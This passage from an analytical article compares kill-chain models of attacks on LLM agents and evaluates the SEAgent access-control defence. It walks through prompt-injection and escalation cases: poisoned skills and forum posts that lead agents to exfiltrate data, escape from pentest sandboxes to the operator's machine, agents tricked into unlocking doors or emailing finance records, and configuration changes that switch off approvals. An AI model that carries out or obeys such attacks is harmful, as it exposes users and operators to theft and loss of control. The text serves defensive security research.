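| Container boundary | The sandbox around the agent's tools | Privilege escalation, impact |
| Host OS interface | The user's command line, files and network | Impact |
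| LLM provider interface | The connection to whoever runs the model | Context manipulation, execution |
| Inter-agent communication | Messages between cooperating agents | All six |

A malicious add-on posing as a Yahoo Finance tool matches the second row. It entered the system as an installable skill (initial access), and its instruction file had the agent tell the user to install a program from the attacker (context manipulation). A user who followed the advice gave the attacker control of the machine (impact). The rules on commands couldn't prevent this because the user, not the agent, ran the program.

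The matrix is also useful when read by column. Only the gateway and messages between agents are marked for credential access, so the gateway is the obvious place to look for leaking tokens. The row for messages between agents needs more caution. All six of its stages are marked, but only one advisory concerned that surface, so the marks are closer to predictions than to findings.

Suwansathit and colleagues have no separate stages for persistence, lateral movement, or command and control. They put poisoned conversation histories under context manipulation and lasting back doors under impact, and they cover the spread between agents in the last row of the matrix. When they combine three advisories into one complete attack, however, they describe it with three Lockheed Martin phases, including command and control.

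### From a container to the operator's machine

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that perform penetration tests, meaning they try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The attacker controls the system under test and uses that control to attack the operator, the person who started the agent.

These agents usually have three main parts. The front-end connects the user to the orchestrator and matters little for most of the attacks. The orchestrator runs the loop around the model and issues the tool calls. The worker carries out those calls, typically in a container, an isolated environment on the operator's machine. The kill chain's stages describe the attacker's path from the worker outwards.

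1. Code execution on the worker: the attacker manipulates the agent into running something that gives the attacker control of the worker.
2. Privilege escalation: the attacker moves to a more valuable container, usually the orchestrator's.
3. Persistence: the attacker alters the agent's source code or related files, so that control returns after the operator resets the worker.
4. Sandbox escape: the attacker gets out of the containers and onto the operator's machine.
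5. Operator infrastructure compromise: the attacker can now run code on that machine and continue from there.

The first stage covers everything that happens to the model, which Suwansathit and colleagues divide into three stages. The manipulation doesn't have to be a prompt injection. An attacker can leave a booby-trapped program where the agent will consider it useful for the test, without giving the model any instructions. Such an attack has no obvious place in the promptware chain, whose first stage is prompt injection.

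Attackers can skip stages here as well, but the agent's design determines which ones. If the agent has no sandbox, stage one leads straight to stage five. An attacker who never reaches the operator's machine may still benefit from two intermediate objectives that Pasquini and colleagues list. One is stealing secrets, such as the keys for paid access to the model. The other is gaining lasting control of the agent, which the attacker can then use against anyone.

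### Chains that begin before the injection

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* probably presents the oldest of these chains, as NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page dates the article to September 11, 2025. The chain's five stages are recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact.

In the recon stage, the attacker finds out how outside data reaches the model, which tools the application uses and where its guardrails are. In the poison stage, the attacker puts malicious input where the model will eventually process it. The hijack stage begins when the model processes that input and its output starts to serve the attacker. In the persist stage, the attacker stores the malicious input in the session history, memory or a shared database, or changes the agent's goals so that it keeps pursuing the attacker's. In the impact stage, the model's output triggers an action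 outside the model, such as a payment.

NVIDIA's kill chain includes a loop called "iterate/pivot" for attacks on agents with more autonomy. After hijacking an agent, the attacker can poison more data sources, rewrite the agent's plan or have it fetch new instructions. NVIDIA therefore treats lateral movement and command and control as steps an attacker may repeat within the loop, rather than as numbered stages.

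NVIDIA's worked example is an application that answers questions from a company's documents. The attacker probes it and discovers that it also collects comments from a developer forum and that its web page can leak data. The attacker writes a forum post with a hidden instruction, and the application adds the post to its database. When another user asks about the same topic, the model reads the post and encodes the related internal documents into its answer. When the user's browser displays the answer, it sends the encoded documents to the attacker's server. Persistence takes no extra effort, because the post stays in the database until someone removes it. The example doesn't use the loop, because the application always follows the same steps.

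*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes a kill chain for agents that use tools through MCP. It puts two stages, reconnaissance and trust building, before injection, and follows injection with escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. In trust building, the attacker makes a series of harmless tool calls so that later ones look normal. *ChainWatch* defines each stage by what a monitor between the agent and its tools could observe. Escalation, for example, appears as a change from reading data to writing it.

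ChainWatch is a design, not yet a working system, and some of the stage labels in its examples fit poorly. In a bank fraud example, the paper labels looking up the list of payees as trust building and transferring the money as exfiltration, and the injection stage never occurs. The paper also predicts that jumps of more than two stages are unlikely, but two of its five examples contain a jump of three.

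### A chain based on the agent's decisions

*The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) applies the observe-orient-decide-act loop to agents that have lasting memory and can carry out multi-step plans. The loop comes from military strategy, where it describes how someone takes in a situation, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out. The paper's chain has four phases, each with a condition for its success.

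- Semantic infection corresponds to "observe". The attacker tries to maximise *p*(payload ∈ *C*ₜ), the probability that the malicious text is in the context window *C* at time *t*. The phase succeeds when that text changes the probabilities of the model's next words enough to affect its reasoning, planning or choice of action.
- Cognitive compromise corresponds to "orient" and "decide". The authors model the agent's planning as a function *f*: (*S*, *G*, *M*) → *A*, which turns the agent's state, goals and memory into a plan of action. The attacker succeeds when the agent commits to a plan that serves the attacker while looking normal.
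- Agency propagation corresponds to "act". The attacker tries to maximise the number of agents that the first victim can infect within a given number of steps through the network of agents that trust each other. One further infected agent is enough for success.
- Systemic execution is the impact, which lies outside the loop. It succeeds when the attack causes real changes in the world, and the authors are most concerned with those that are hard to undo.

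The formulas define the phases but don't measure anything. The condition for the first phase is also less exact than it looks, because any text in the context window changes the model's word probabilities at least slightly. Whether the first phase has occurred therefore depends on whether the change affects what the agent does, and once it does, the second phase has more or less begun.

Piccardo and colleagues illustrate the chain with an invented scenario about a travel assistant. An email with hidden instructions leads the assistant to adopt the goal of opening a "verification wallet". The assistant passes the request in fragments through a second agent that handles logistics, which results in an irreversible cryptocurrency payment. The scenario shows that the four phases can describe such an attack, but it isn't evidence that real attacks proceed this way, because they wrote the attack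 to fit the phases.

The third phase, "Act", is the hardest to apply widely because it requires a second agent. Piccardo and colleagues reserve the term for interactions with other agents, though it seems to cover any tool call. An attack on an agent that works alone therefore has to skip from phase two to phase four.

### The chains side by side

The table groups the stages by what happens in them. Each number is a stage's position in its own chain, and a dash means the chain has no separate stage for that event.

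| What happens | Brodt and colleagues | Suwansathit and colleagues | Pasquini and colleagues | Piccardo and colleagues | NVIDIA | Narayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker prepares | – | – | – | – | 1 Recon | 1 Reconnaissance, 2 Trust building |
| Malicious content gets in | 1 Initial access | 1 Initial access | 1 Code execution on worker | 1 Semantic infection | 2 Poison | 3 Injection |
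| The model starts to serve the attacker | 2 Privilege escalation, if it would refuse | 2 Context manipulation | 1 Code execution on worker | 2 Cognitive compromise | 3 Hijack | 3 Injection |
| The model explores its surroundings for the attacker | 3 Reconnaissance | – | – | – | – | – |
| The agent runs tools or code for the attacker | 7 Actions on objective | 3 Execution | 1 Code execution on worker | 4 Systemic execution | 3 Hijack | 4 Escalation |
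| The attacker gains wider access to the system | – | 4 Credential access, 5 Privilege escalation | 2 Privilege escalation, 4 Sandbox escape | – | – | 4 Escalation |
| The foothold lasts | 4 Persistence | – | 3 Persistence | – | 4 Persist | – |
| The attacker sends new orders | 5 Command and control | – | – | – | Iterate/pivot | – |
| The attack spreads | 6 Lateral movement | – | 2 Privilege escalation | 3 Agency propagation | Iterate/pivot | 5 Lateral movement |
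| The attacker reaches the goal | 7 Actions on objective | 6 Impact | 5 Operator infrastructure compromise | 4 Systemic execution | 5 Impact | 6 Exfiltration |

The privilege escalation stage in Pasquini and colleagues' kill chain appears in two rows because, as they acknowledge, moving between containers and gaining privileges are almost the same thing in these systems.

### Where the attack begins

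NVIDIA's chain and the one from Brodt and colleagues start at different points, so they label the calendar invitation attack from the first section differently. In NVIDIA's chain, finding out that Google's assistant reads the titles of invitations would be recon, sending the invitation would be poison, and the assistant's response to the user's question would be hijack. Brodt and colleagues start when the title enters the context window. They record no reconnaissance, because the attackers had done their research in advance, and they count the invitation's presence in the calendar as persistence. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim that few attacks on agents involve reconnaissance means little unless the reader knows which chain it is based on.

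Starting the chain late also hides the delay between planting an instruction and its taking effect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) proposes a lifecycle that separates the two. An attacker inserts malicious content, and the agent comes across it, interprets it as an instruction or as evidence, and acts. The attack may then persist and spread. This order suits the Morris II worm better than the promptware order does, since it places the storing of the email before the model first reads it. Defenders carry out the sixth and last stage, detection and recovery, so it isn't really a stage of the attack.

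### The model or the host

Brodt and colleagues' promptware chain can end where Pasquini and colleagues' chain begins. One possible action on objective in the promptware chain is to run the attacker's code, which Brodt and colleagues say may start a new and unrelated kill chain. Pasquini and colleagues consider their five stages a detailed view of the exploitation phase in the traditional Lockheed Martin chain, after which the attacker installs software and sets up command and control as usual. An attacker can therefore use promptware to get code running in the worker, then the five stages to reach the operator's machine, and then the rest of the Lockheed Martin chain.

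The same word can mean different things on either side of that boundary. Persistence in the promptware chain is usually an instruction stored in memory or in a document, while for Pasquini and colleagues it is typically altered source code. Clearing the agent's memory removes an instruction stored there but leaves altered code in place.

Command and control has the same problem. In a 2024 demonstration against Claude's Computer Use feature, which lets the model operate a computer, a prompt injection led the agent to run ordinary malware that connected to the attacker's server. Brodt and colleagues leave the command and control column blank for this attack because the connection runs outside the model, and they list it under actions on objective. This is consistent with their definition, but someone who reads only that column would not learn that the attacker could control the computer remotely.

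Suwansathit and colleagues cover attacks on both the model, through context manipulation, and the software around it, through credential access and privilege escalation. Piccardo and colleagues concentrate on the model's reasoning and include no stage for escaping a sandbox.

### One product or all agents

A kill chain meant for all agents has to cover both a search assistant with one tool and a coding agent with access to a whole computer. Brodt and colleagues make most stages optional for this reason, so a defender can't tell from their chain alone which stages matter in a particular product.

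Pasquini and colleagues can say more about this because the agents they studied have similar parts. If the worker is in a container and the orchestrator is outside it, an attacker trying to reach the orchestrator has to cross that boundary. A defender can work out the necessary stages from a diagram of the system. But the chain is not much use for an assistant that has no worker and runs no code.

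Suwansathit and colleagues fall in between. They expect context manipulation to occur in any system that puts a language model between input and execution, and present the other stages as suitable for personal agents in general. But the ten attack surfaces come from OpenClaw's architecture. A security team with a different product could probably keep the columns of the matrix but would have to write many of the rows itself.

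## What happens at stage four, privilege escalation?

Privilege escalation means gaining the ability to do more than the attacker's current position, or the user's task, allows. Counting from initial access, it is the fourth tactic in ATT&CK, after execution and persistence. This number reflects only the layout of the matrix, since ATT&CK's tactics have no required order.

Taxonomies for AI often put privilege escalation at a different stage. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has AI Model Access between initial access and execution, so privilege escalation is fifth counting from initial access, and fourth only without that column. Brodt and colleagues put it second, and Suwansathit and colleagues put it fifth. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), another analysis of the OpenClaw framework, covers it under its fifth stage, execution. The ChainWatch design puts a stage called escalation fourth, but only because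 it counts two preparation stages before the injection.

Pasquini and colleagues put privilege escalation second in their kill chain and sandbox escape fourth. MITRE classifies sandbox escape under Privilege Escalation, so anyone who translates the chain into ATLAS will use the same tactic for both stages.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "privilege", which has at least four meanings in work on agents: what the model is willing to do, which actions the task needs, the combined effect of a series of permitted actions, and what rights the attacker has on the machine or over the agent's rules.

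### What the model is willing to do

Brodt and colleagues treat a model's refusals as the privilege boundary, which an attacker crosses with a jailbreak. They acknowledge that this differs from privilege escalation in traditional computing. Still, if a banking assistant can transfer money but refuses suspicious transfers, an attacker who overcomes the refusal can make transfers that were previously blocked.

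However, a refusal is a weak boundary. An operating system consistently denies a file to a user without permission, while a model may refuse a request and then comply when it is reworded. A successful jailbreak also adds no new permission that a defender could find and revoke. Pasquini and colleagues design their proposed architecture on the assumption that the model will behave arbitrarily and maliciously. A jailbreak does not escalate privileges in such a design, because the defender never relied on refusals.

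This kind of escalation also covers quite different methods. *SoK* sorts the methods that Brodt and colleagues label as privilege escalation into several of its own families. Role-play belongs to one and obfuscated instructions to another. A third includes attempts to override earlier instructions and instructions that make the agent call a tool only when some condition is met. A filter that recognises role-play will probably miss these conditional instructions.

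### What the task needs

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. They apply it to each request. Let *q* be the user's request and *T*(*q*) the minimal set of actions that fulfils it. An action is either a tool call, including its arguments, or a message from one agent to another. If *A*ᵢ is the set of actions that the agents generate at step *i*, privilege escalation occurs when

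∃ *i*, ∃ *τ* ∈ *A*ᵢ : *τ* ∉ *T*(*q*)

In words, some agent at some step takes an action that the request didn't require.

An attack by Ji and colleagues shows why a tool call's arguments matter. A homeowner asks an assistant to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker has added text to the message that makes the assistant pick up the attacker's ID instead. The assistant makes the two calls the task needs in the right order, reading the message and then granting access, but the second call contains the attacker's ID, so it isn't in *T*(*q*). The attack succeeded against CaMeL, a defence that plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone so that untrusted text can't change it.

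The definition has some difficulties. It relies on what Ji and colleagues call an oracle to supply *T*(*q*), and they admit that a real system often can't know this set in advance. Many requests also have more than one minimal solution. For example, an assistant could find a file by searching for its name or by listing a folder.

The formula doesn't include an attacker, either, so an assistant that looks up the weather for no reason meets the definition of privilege escalation. Ji and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents overstep only when adversarial input prompts them to. The formula also leaves out some attacks. It covers tool calls and messages between agents but not the reply to the user, so it doesn't count as escalation if a file causes the assistant to write a false summary without any extra call.

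### What permitted calls add up to

An agent can do harm through a series of calls, even if it has permission to make each one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, treats this as semantic privilege escalation, where harm comes from "the composition of authorized actions rather than from any single action". For example, a payroll assistant may be allowed to read the salary list and send email, but it shouldn't email the list to a stranger.

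One way to formalise this is to let *P* be the set of calls that the user's credentials permit, and *F* the set of sequences of calls that the user or their employer would accept. A sequence (*τ*₁, …, *τ*ₙ) is an escalation if every *τ*ᵢ is in *P* but the sequence is not in *F*. Organisations already record *P*, more or less, in their permission systems, but hardly anyone has written down *F*, which would be very long.

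Smartphones have had a similar problem. Ji and colleagues describe collusion between Android apps, in which one app reads the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to another that can reach the internet. Neither app could steal the credentials alone, but an agent with both permissions could.

According to *Taming OpenClaw*, attackers often split malicious behaviour into steps that each look harmless. In its demonstration, the combined steps used up the machine's resources and disrupted the service.

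Chu divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory and tool execution, and claims to prove that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack located at another. This strong claim depends a good deal on where one decides that an attack is located. But the problem is clear for a filter that inspects calls one at a time, since each call in such an attack is acceptable on its own.

### Rights on the host and over the agent's rules

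MITRE's definition of the Privilege Escalation tactic in ATLAS, trying to gain higher-level permissions, is the closest to the meaning in traditional security. MITRE's examples range from root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, to an ordinary account with permission to perform one specific function. Suwansathit and colleagues similarly mean using stolen credentials or weak policies to run things with higher privileges. The movement between containers that Pasquini and colleagues describe also fits this meaning. So does a problem that *Taming OpenClaw* describes as frequent, in which a badly configured sandbox lets a restricted session reach sensitive tools on the host machine.

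A less obvious way to escalate privileges is to change the rules that govern the agent. If an attacker changes the setting that determines which commands need the user's approval, the agent can run more commands without approval from then on, even though it runs under the same account. Unlike a jailbreak, this leaves a changed setting that a defender can find and restore.

These meanings help explain why the taxonomies put privilege escalation at different stages. A refusal can stop the attack as soon as the model reads the attacker's instructions, so Brodt and colleagues put the jailbreak second. Attackers have to find credentials before they can use them, so Suwansathit and colleagues put escalation after credential access. The first thing the agent does for the attacker may be an action that the task doesn't need. Escalation and execution then happen at once, which is roughly how *Taming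 OpenClaw* treats them.

### The techniques in ATLAS

MITRE links four techniques to the Privilege Escalation tactic.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Closest meaning of privilege | Other tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Uses the credentials of an existing account | Rights on the system | Initial Access |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Gets an agent to use its tools for the attacker | What the task needs | Execution, Lateral Movement |
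| LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse | What the model is willing to do | Defense Evasion |
| Escape to Host (AML.T0105) | Breaks out of a container or sandbox | Rights on the host | None |

Tool invocation is only a loose match. MITRE points out that an agent may have tools its users can't reach directly, so an attacker who controls the agent gains access to those tools. MITRE is comparing the attacker's access with what they had before, while Ji and colleagues compare the agent's actions with what the user asked for.

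The two comparisons usually agree, but they can differ when the attacker is a user. Suppose a guest asks a smart-home assistant to open the front door, which only the owner may do. If the assistant complies, the guest has gained a power that guests aren't supposed to have. But the minimal set of actions for the guest's request includes opening the door, so the formula doesn't count it as escalation. Ji and colleagues do list malicious users as a source of privilege escalation, but their test of this case joined the guest's instruction to a harmless request from the owner, so opening the door wasn't part of the task. The definition therefore works only if someone has already decided whose request *q* is.

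Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a program uses authority the attacker lacks on the attacker's behalf. Ji and colleagues demonstrated one between two agents. A user installs a third-party web search agent whose hidden system prompt tells it to message the smart lock agent before every search. The lock agent responds by unlocking the door, although the search agent never has access to the unlocking tool. The same thing can happen with a search agent that has no malicious prompt if a web page injects the instruction.

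None of the four techniques covers harm caused by combining permitted calls. MITRE lists data theft through an agent's tools under Exfiltration, so an analyst would probably record such a theft as exfiltration and might not record an escalation.

The technique for changing an agent's own rules, Modify AI Agent Configuration, is also listed outside Privilege Escalation, under Persistence and Defense Evasion. But in the Escape to Host entry's example, an attacker modifies an agent's configuration to turn off safety features or confirmations so that its tools run on the host. A defender who reads only the Privilege Escalation column will see the escape but not the separate entry for the configuration change that made it possible.

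### A file summary, stage by stage

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to summarise a file from a supplier. The task needs two actions, reading the file and running a summarising tool. The file contains hidden instructions, and after reading it the assistant also reads a finance record and emails it to the supplier. The assistant uses the employee's token, a credential that permits both extra actions.

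In ATT&CK's order, the attack goes as follows.

1. Initial access: the file reaches the company, and the employee gives it to the assistant. If the supplier emailed it, ATLAS's Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application fits.
2. Execution: the assistant reads the file, the hidden instructions enter the context window, and the model starts to generate calls for the supplier. MITRE assigns prompt injection to this tactic, although the entry's description also mentions initial access.
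3. Persistence: the attack doesn't need any. The file may stay in the company's storage and work again when a colleague asks for a summary, but this theft is over within one session.
4. Privilege escalation: the assistant reads the finance record and sends the email.

Whether the fourth step really is an escalation depends on the definition.

| What counts as escalation | Reading the finance record | Sending the email |
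|---|---|---|
| Overcoming a refusal (Brodt and colleagues) | Only if the model would have refused | Only if the model would have refused |
| An action the request doesn't need (Ji and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| A harmful combination of permitted actions (Chu) | No | Yes, together with the reading |
| Use of tools the attacker couldn't otherwise reach (MITRE, tool invocation) | Yes | Yes |
| Higher permissions for the account or on the host (Suwansathit and colleagues; Pasquini and colleagues) | No | No |

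For Ji and colleagues, *T*(*q*) contains only reading the supplier's file and summarising it. Any action outside that set counts as escalation, so the escalation occurs when the assistant reads the finance record, before anything has left the company. If escalation instead requires the combination of actions, it occurs only when the assistant sends the email. A company that mainly wants to prevent theft can wait until then to intervene, but one that also worries about what its assistant reads has to intervene earlier.

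The last row is negative because the token is the same before and after the attack. The employee may read the record and send email, so nothing would look wrong in a log of permissions and calls. Suwansathit and colleagues count a weak policy as privilege escalation only if the attacker gains higher-privilege execution as a result. Nothing here runs with higher privileges than before, so the attack doesn't qualify, even if one argues that letting an assistant email strangers without approval is a weak policy.

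Small changes to the example would lead to different answers. If the model hesitates to write to an unknown address until it reads a convincing excuse in the file, Brodt and colleagues would count an escalation. If the hidden instructions first switch off the approval step for outgoing mail, the attacker has gained rights over the agent's rules. If the employee had asked the assistant to email the summary to the supplier, sending an email would be part of the task, and the only sign of a problem would be the finance record in it.

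Any count of how often attacks reach this stage therefore depends on the definition behind it.

### Access control by information flow

Ji and colleagues also built and tested a defence, SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules determine what may run, regardless of what a program requests. Separate software applies these rules to the agent's tool calls, so manipulating the model doesn't change them. Nobody can give SEAgent the minimal set *T*(*q*) in advance, so its rules depend on where information comes from and where it goes.

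SEAgent keeps a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a request, with an arrow for each flow of information between them. Each tool has five labels:

- what it acts on (the local system, an external service or a physical device)
- whether it reads, writes or executes something
- how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high)
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
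- whether its output is general or personal

Agents have only the trust label, while databases have both the trust and privacy labels. Before a tool call runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules, starting with the most specific, and applies the first match. A rule can block the call, prompt the user or allow the call. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after each request. Clearing the graph keeps an old web search from making a later, unrelated call look suspicious. If SEAgent cleared only the graph, a malicious instruction from an earlier search could stay in the context and influence the agent later without any visible link to its source. A memory module restores the earlier material that a new request needs, along with a record of where it came from.

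The tests used four rules, all of which block calls.

- Unfiltered output from an external tool must not lead to a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity.
- Output from a tool labelled personal and highly sensitive must not lead to an email.
- Content from an unfiltered database must not lead to any operation above low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent must not cause any operation above low sensitivity, whether directly or through another agent.

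In the file-summary example, none of these rules would stop the assistant from reading the finance record, because the first rule covers only writing and executing. That rule would block the email if the file reader counts as an external tool with unfiltered output. If the file reader counts as local, the label for tools that handle files on the machine, only the second rule could block the email. The second rule applies only if the finance tool's output is labeled "personal". That label is meant for data like health records and passwords, and it may not cover a company's accounts.

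So the assistant escalates its privileges twice by Ji and colleagues' definition, and their rules stop at most one of those escalations. In practice, the rules reflect Chu's concern with combinations of calls more than the idea of a minimal set.

### Attack success

Ji and colleagues used two existing collections of simulated attacks. InjecAgent has 80 tools, and its attacks trick an agent into making a harmful tool call or into collecting private data and emailing it out. They added a version of the harmful-call attacks in which the malicious instructions come from a poisoned database. AgentDojo has 74 tools in four settings: office work, banking, Slack and travel. For comparison, they tested both an undefended agent and IsolateGPT, an earlier system in which a central model makes a plan and each tool sits in its own compartment with its own model.

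The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, as a range where there are several categories.

| Attacks | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful tool call | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% via the central model, 3–6% via a compartment | 0% |
| AgentDojo, all settings | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

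On InjecAgent, SEAgent's rules blocked calls about as often as attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. In one category of data theft, for instance, the rules blocked calls in 43.9% of cases, and attacks on the undefended agent succeeded in 43.3%. This suggests that the rules, rather than the model's own resistance, produced the zero attack success rates.

The zeros are impressive, but nobody designed these attacks to get around SEAgent. The second rule is also specific to the email tool, and the data thefts in InjecAgent all use email. An attacker who knew the rules would presumably send the data another way, such as in a chat message, though the first rule might still catch that.

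There is less evidence on attacks between agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for these attacks and showed only that SEAgent blocks the search agent from unlocking the door. They reported no experiment with malicious users, but argued that one user's instructions can't affect another's session because SEAgent keeps each user's context, memory and graph separate.

### The cost to useful work

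A defence that blocked every tool call would also score 0%, so the results mean little without a measure of how much useful work the agent can still do. Ji and colleagues measured this on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 52 tools and 214 tasks. In one test they merged each conversation into a single request and left SEAgent's memory module off. In the other they kept the original conversations and turned the module on. The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls.

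| Tools in the task | Single request: no defence | Single request: SEAgent | Conversation: no defence | Conversation: SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

SEAgent did about as well as the undefended agent in the single-request version, and much better than IsolateGPT, which scored between 37% and 54%. SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent this, as Ji and colleagues say, but it would also switch off the first rule for a website that anyone can edit.

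The conversation version looks worse. Overall accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which Ji and colleagues call modest, but accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. They don't report false alarms for this version, so it's unclear whether the rules or the memory module caused the drop. SEAgent also took about three times as long on tasks with one or two tools, although Ji and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to fixed overhead that matters less in longer conversations.

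Ji and colleagues also ran SEAgent on 60 simulated travel and mortgage tasks with several cooperating agents. It met slightly more of the goals in the travel tasks (74% against 72%) and clearly more in the mortgage tasks (63% against 52%), with fewer tokens in both. But they didn't enforce the rules, because a language model simulated the tools and there were no real data sources to label. The results therefore reflect the memory module and don't measure how enforcing the rules would affect goals met or tokens used.

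The low number of false alarms may not carry over to real assistants. In the example of the homeowner and his daughter, if the tool that reads messages is external and unfiltered, the first rule keeps both the attacker and the daughter out of the house, because the flow from message to door is the same and only the ID differs. People often want assistants to act on text from outside, for example to pay an invoice or accept an invitation. A company could replace some of the blocks with a question to the user, or write rules about particular arguments, which SEAgent allows. Asking the user relies on their attention, and writing the rules requires someone to know the right arguments beforehand.

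### What SEAgent doesn't stop

Ji and colleagues assume all tools come from a trusted source. This excludes poisoned tools, even though they account for most of the agent-only entries MITRE rates as Realized. If an email tool secretly adds a blind-copy recipient, SEAgent's graph shows an ordinary email.

The labels can also be wrong or out of date. SEAgent doesn't change them while it runs, so a tool that turns malicious after an update keeps its old labels. For the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. On the 80 InjecAgent tools, the model and the human labellers had a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.95 overall, but only 0.77 on sensitivity. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the people rated it as moderate because it could help with phishing. Of the four rules, only the one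 about email restricts low-sensitivity tools, so an error like this can let an attack through.

SEAgent's rule matching may also have a gap. All four rules describe a path with a wildcard in the middle. The published algorithm compares a rule only with paths of the same length, so the wildcard seems to stand for exactly one step. Taken literally, the rule about unverified agents would catch the search agent when it goes through the lock agent, but would miss it if it went through two agents. The software may be more flexible than the published algorithm, since Ji and colleagues say the wildcards cover indirect routes.

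SEAgent checks only the tool calls that agents make, so it cannot stop other kinds of escalation. A jailbreak that produces only text involves no tool call, and an attacker who has escaped the sandbox can run programs on the host directly. Users can also weaken the protection when a rule asks for approval, because they can choose to allow the same flow permanently. SEAgent then adds an exception that takes priority over its other rules.

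## Do recorded attacks on agents follow the stages?

Attacks on agents often involve several of the stages, but there is little evidence that the stages occur in a fixed order. Five relevant studies from 2026 cover published attacks, malicious add-ons, security advisories, tests of complete systems, and traffic to a decoy server. Most of their results concern which stages an attack involves, not their order.

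### How many stages the promptware cases reach

Brodt and colleagues applied their seven-stage chain to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They gave each case a row with one column per stage and left the column blank if the attack skipped that stage. Counting the filled columns gives these totals.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more | Average |
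|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) | 3.95 |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) | 3.78 |

Brodt and colleagues write in their abstract that at least 21 attacks reach four or more stages, but in their introduction they write at least 15. Counting the rows gives 22, and 15 is the number for the last period alone. They also mention two five-stage attacks in 2024, but the rows have three, and in one passage they count six attacks with persistence that year instead of five. The differences are small, but the rows are the better source for anyone quoting the study.

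Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have covered steadily more of the chain, but most of the increase comes from comparing later years with 2023, which has only three cases. Between 2024 and the last period, the average rose by just 0.2 of a stage. If three of the later four-stage attacks had one stage fewer, the share with four or more would be about the same in those two periods. No attack in the table covers more than five stages, which the Morris II worm had already reached in March 2024.

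The totals for each stage show where the extra length comes from.

| Stage | 2023 (3 cases) | 2024 (12) | 2025 to January 2026 (21) | All (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

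Nearly every attack has at least three stages. An attack must gain access and achieve something to count as one, and Brodt and colleagues find privilege escalation in all but three attacks. A fourth stage therefore depends on whether the attack lasts or spreads. All 22 attacks with four or more stages have persistence, lateral movement or both, and the other 14 have neither.

### What fills the privilege escalation column

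The 33 entries for privilege escalation use 11 different labels. "Control bypass" appears 12 times and "instruction override" 10 times. Role-play jailbreaks and obfuscated instructions appear twice each, and the remaining seven labels once each.

A role-play jailbreak clearly fits the chain's definition of privilege escalation, which is overcoming a model's refusal. "Approval bypass", the label for an attack on the coding tool Cursor, seems to refer to the user's approval rather than the model's refusal. Three other labels appear to describe how the application normally works: "automatic tool invocation" and "automatic RAG mixing", for two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and "zero-click RAG", for an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise. In the Gemini attack, sharing a document or calendar invitation with the victim was enough to set off the theft. That explains how the malicious text reached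 the model, but it isn't obvious that the attack had to overcome any refusal.

If an analyst left those three entries blank, 19 attacks instead of 22 would reach four stages. Without the column, only nine would. The figure of 22 therefore depends a good deal on how generously the analyst fills in this column.

### The rare stages

The only case of reconnaissance is an August 2024 study in which an injected prompt made an application's model identify the application's assets and decide what to do next. The two cases of command and control are the ChatGPT ZombAI demonstration and Reprompt.

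The chain counts neither research before the injection nor remote control through ordinary malware, so we can't conclude that attackers have little use for these stages. Most of these attacks targeted a known product, and Brodt and colleagues observe that attackers who can run code usually switch to ordinary malware.

Persistence is common partly because the definition is easy to meet. In 9 of the 17 cases, it means that a malicious message, document or invitation stays where the application can retrieve it again. That is true of many indirect injections, so whoever classifies the attacks has to decide which ones to count. For example, the IdentityMesh attack on the Comet browser and an attack that planted a back door through GitHub Copilot both started from a GitHub issue, a public post about a software project. Brodt and colleagues record persistence for IdentityMesh but not for the Copilot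 attack. Differences in how the two products retrieve issues may justify this, but the table includes no explanation.

### What attackers put in malicious skills

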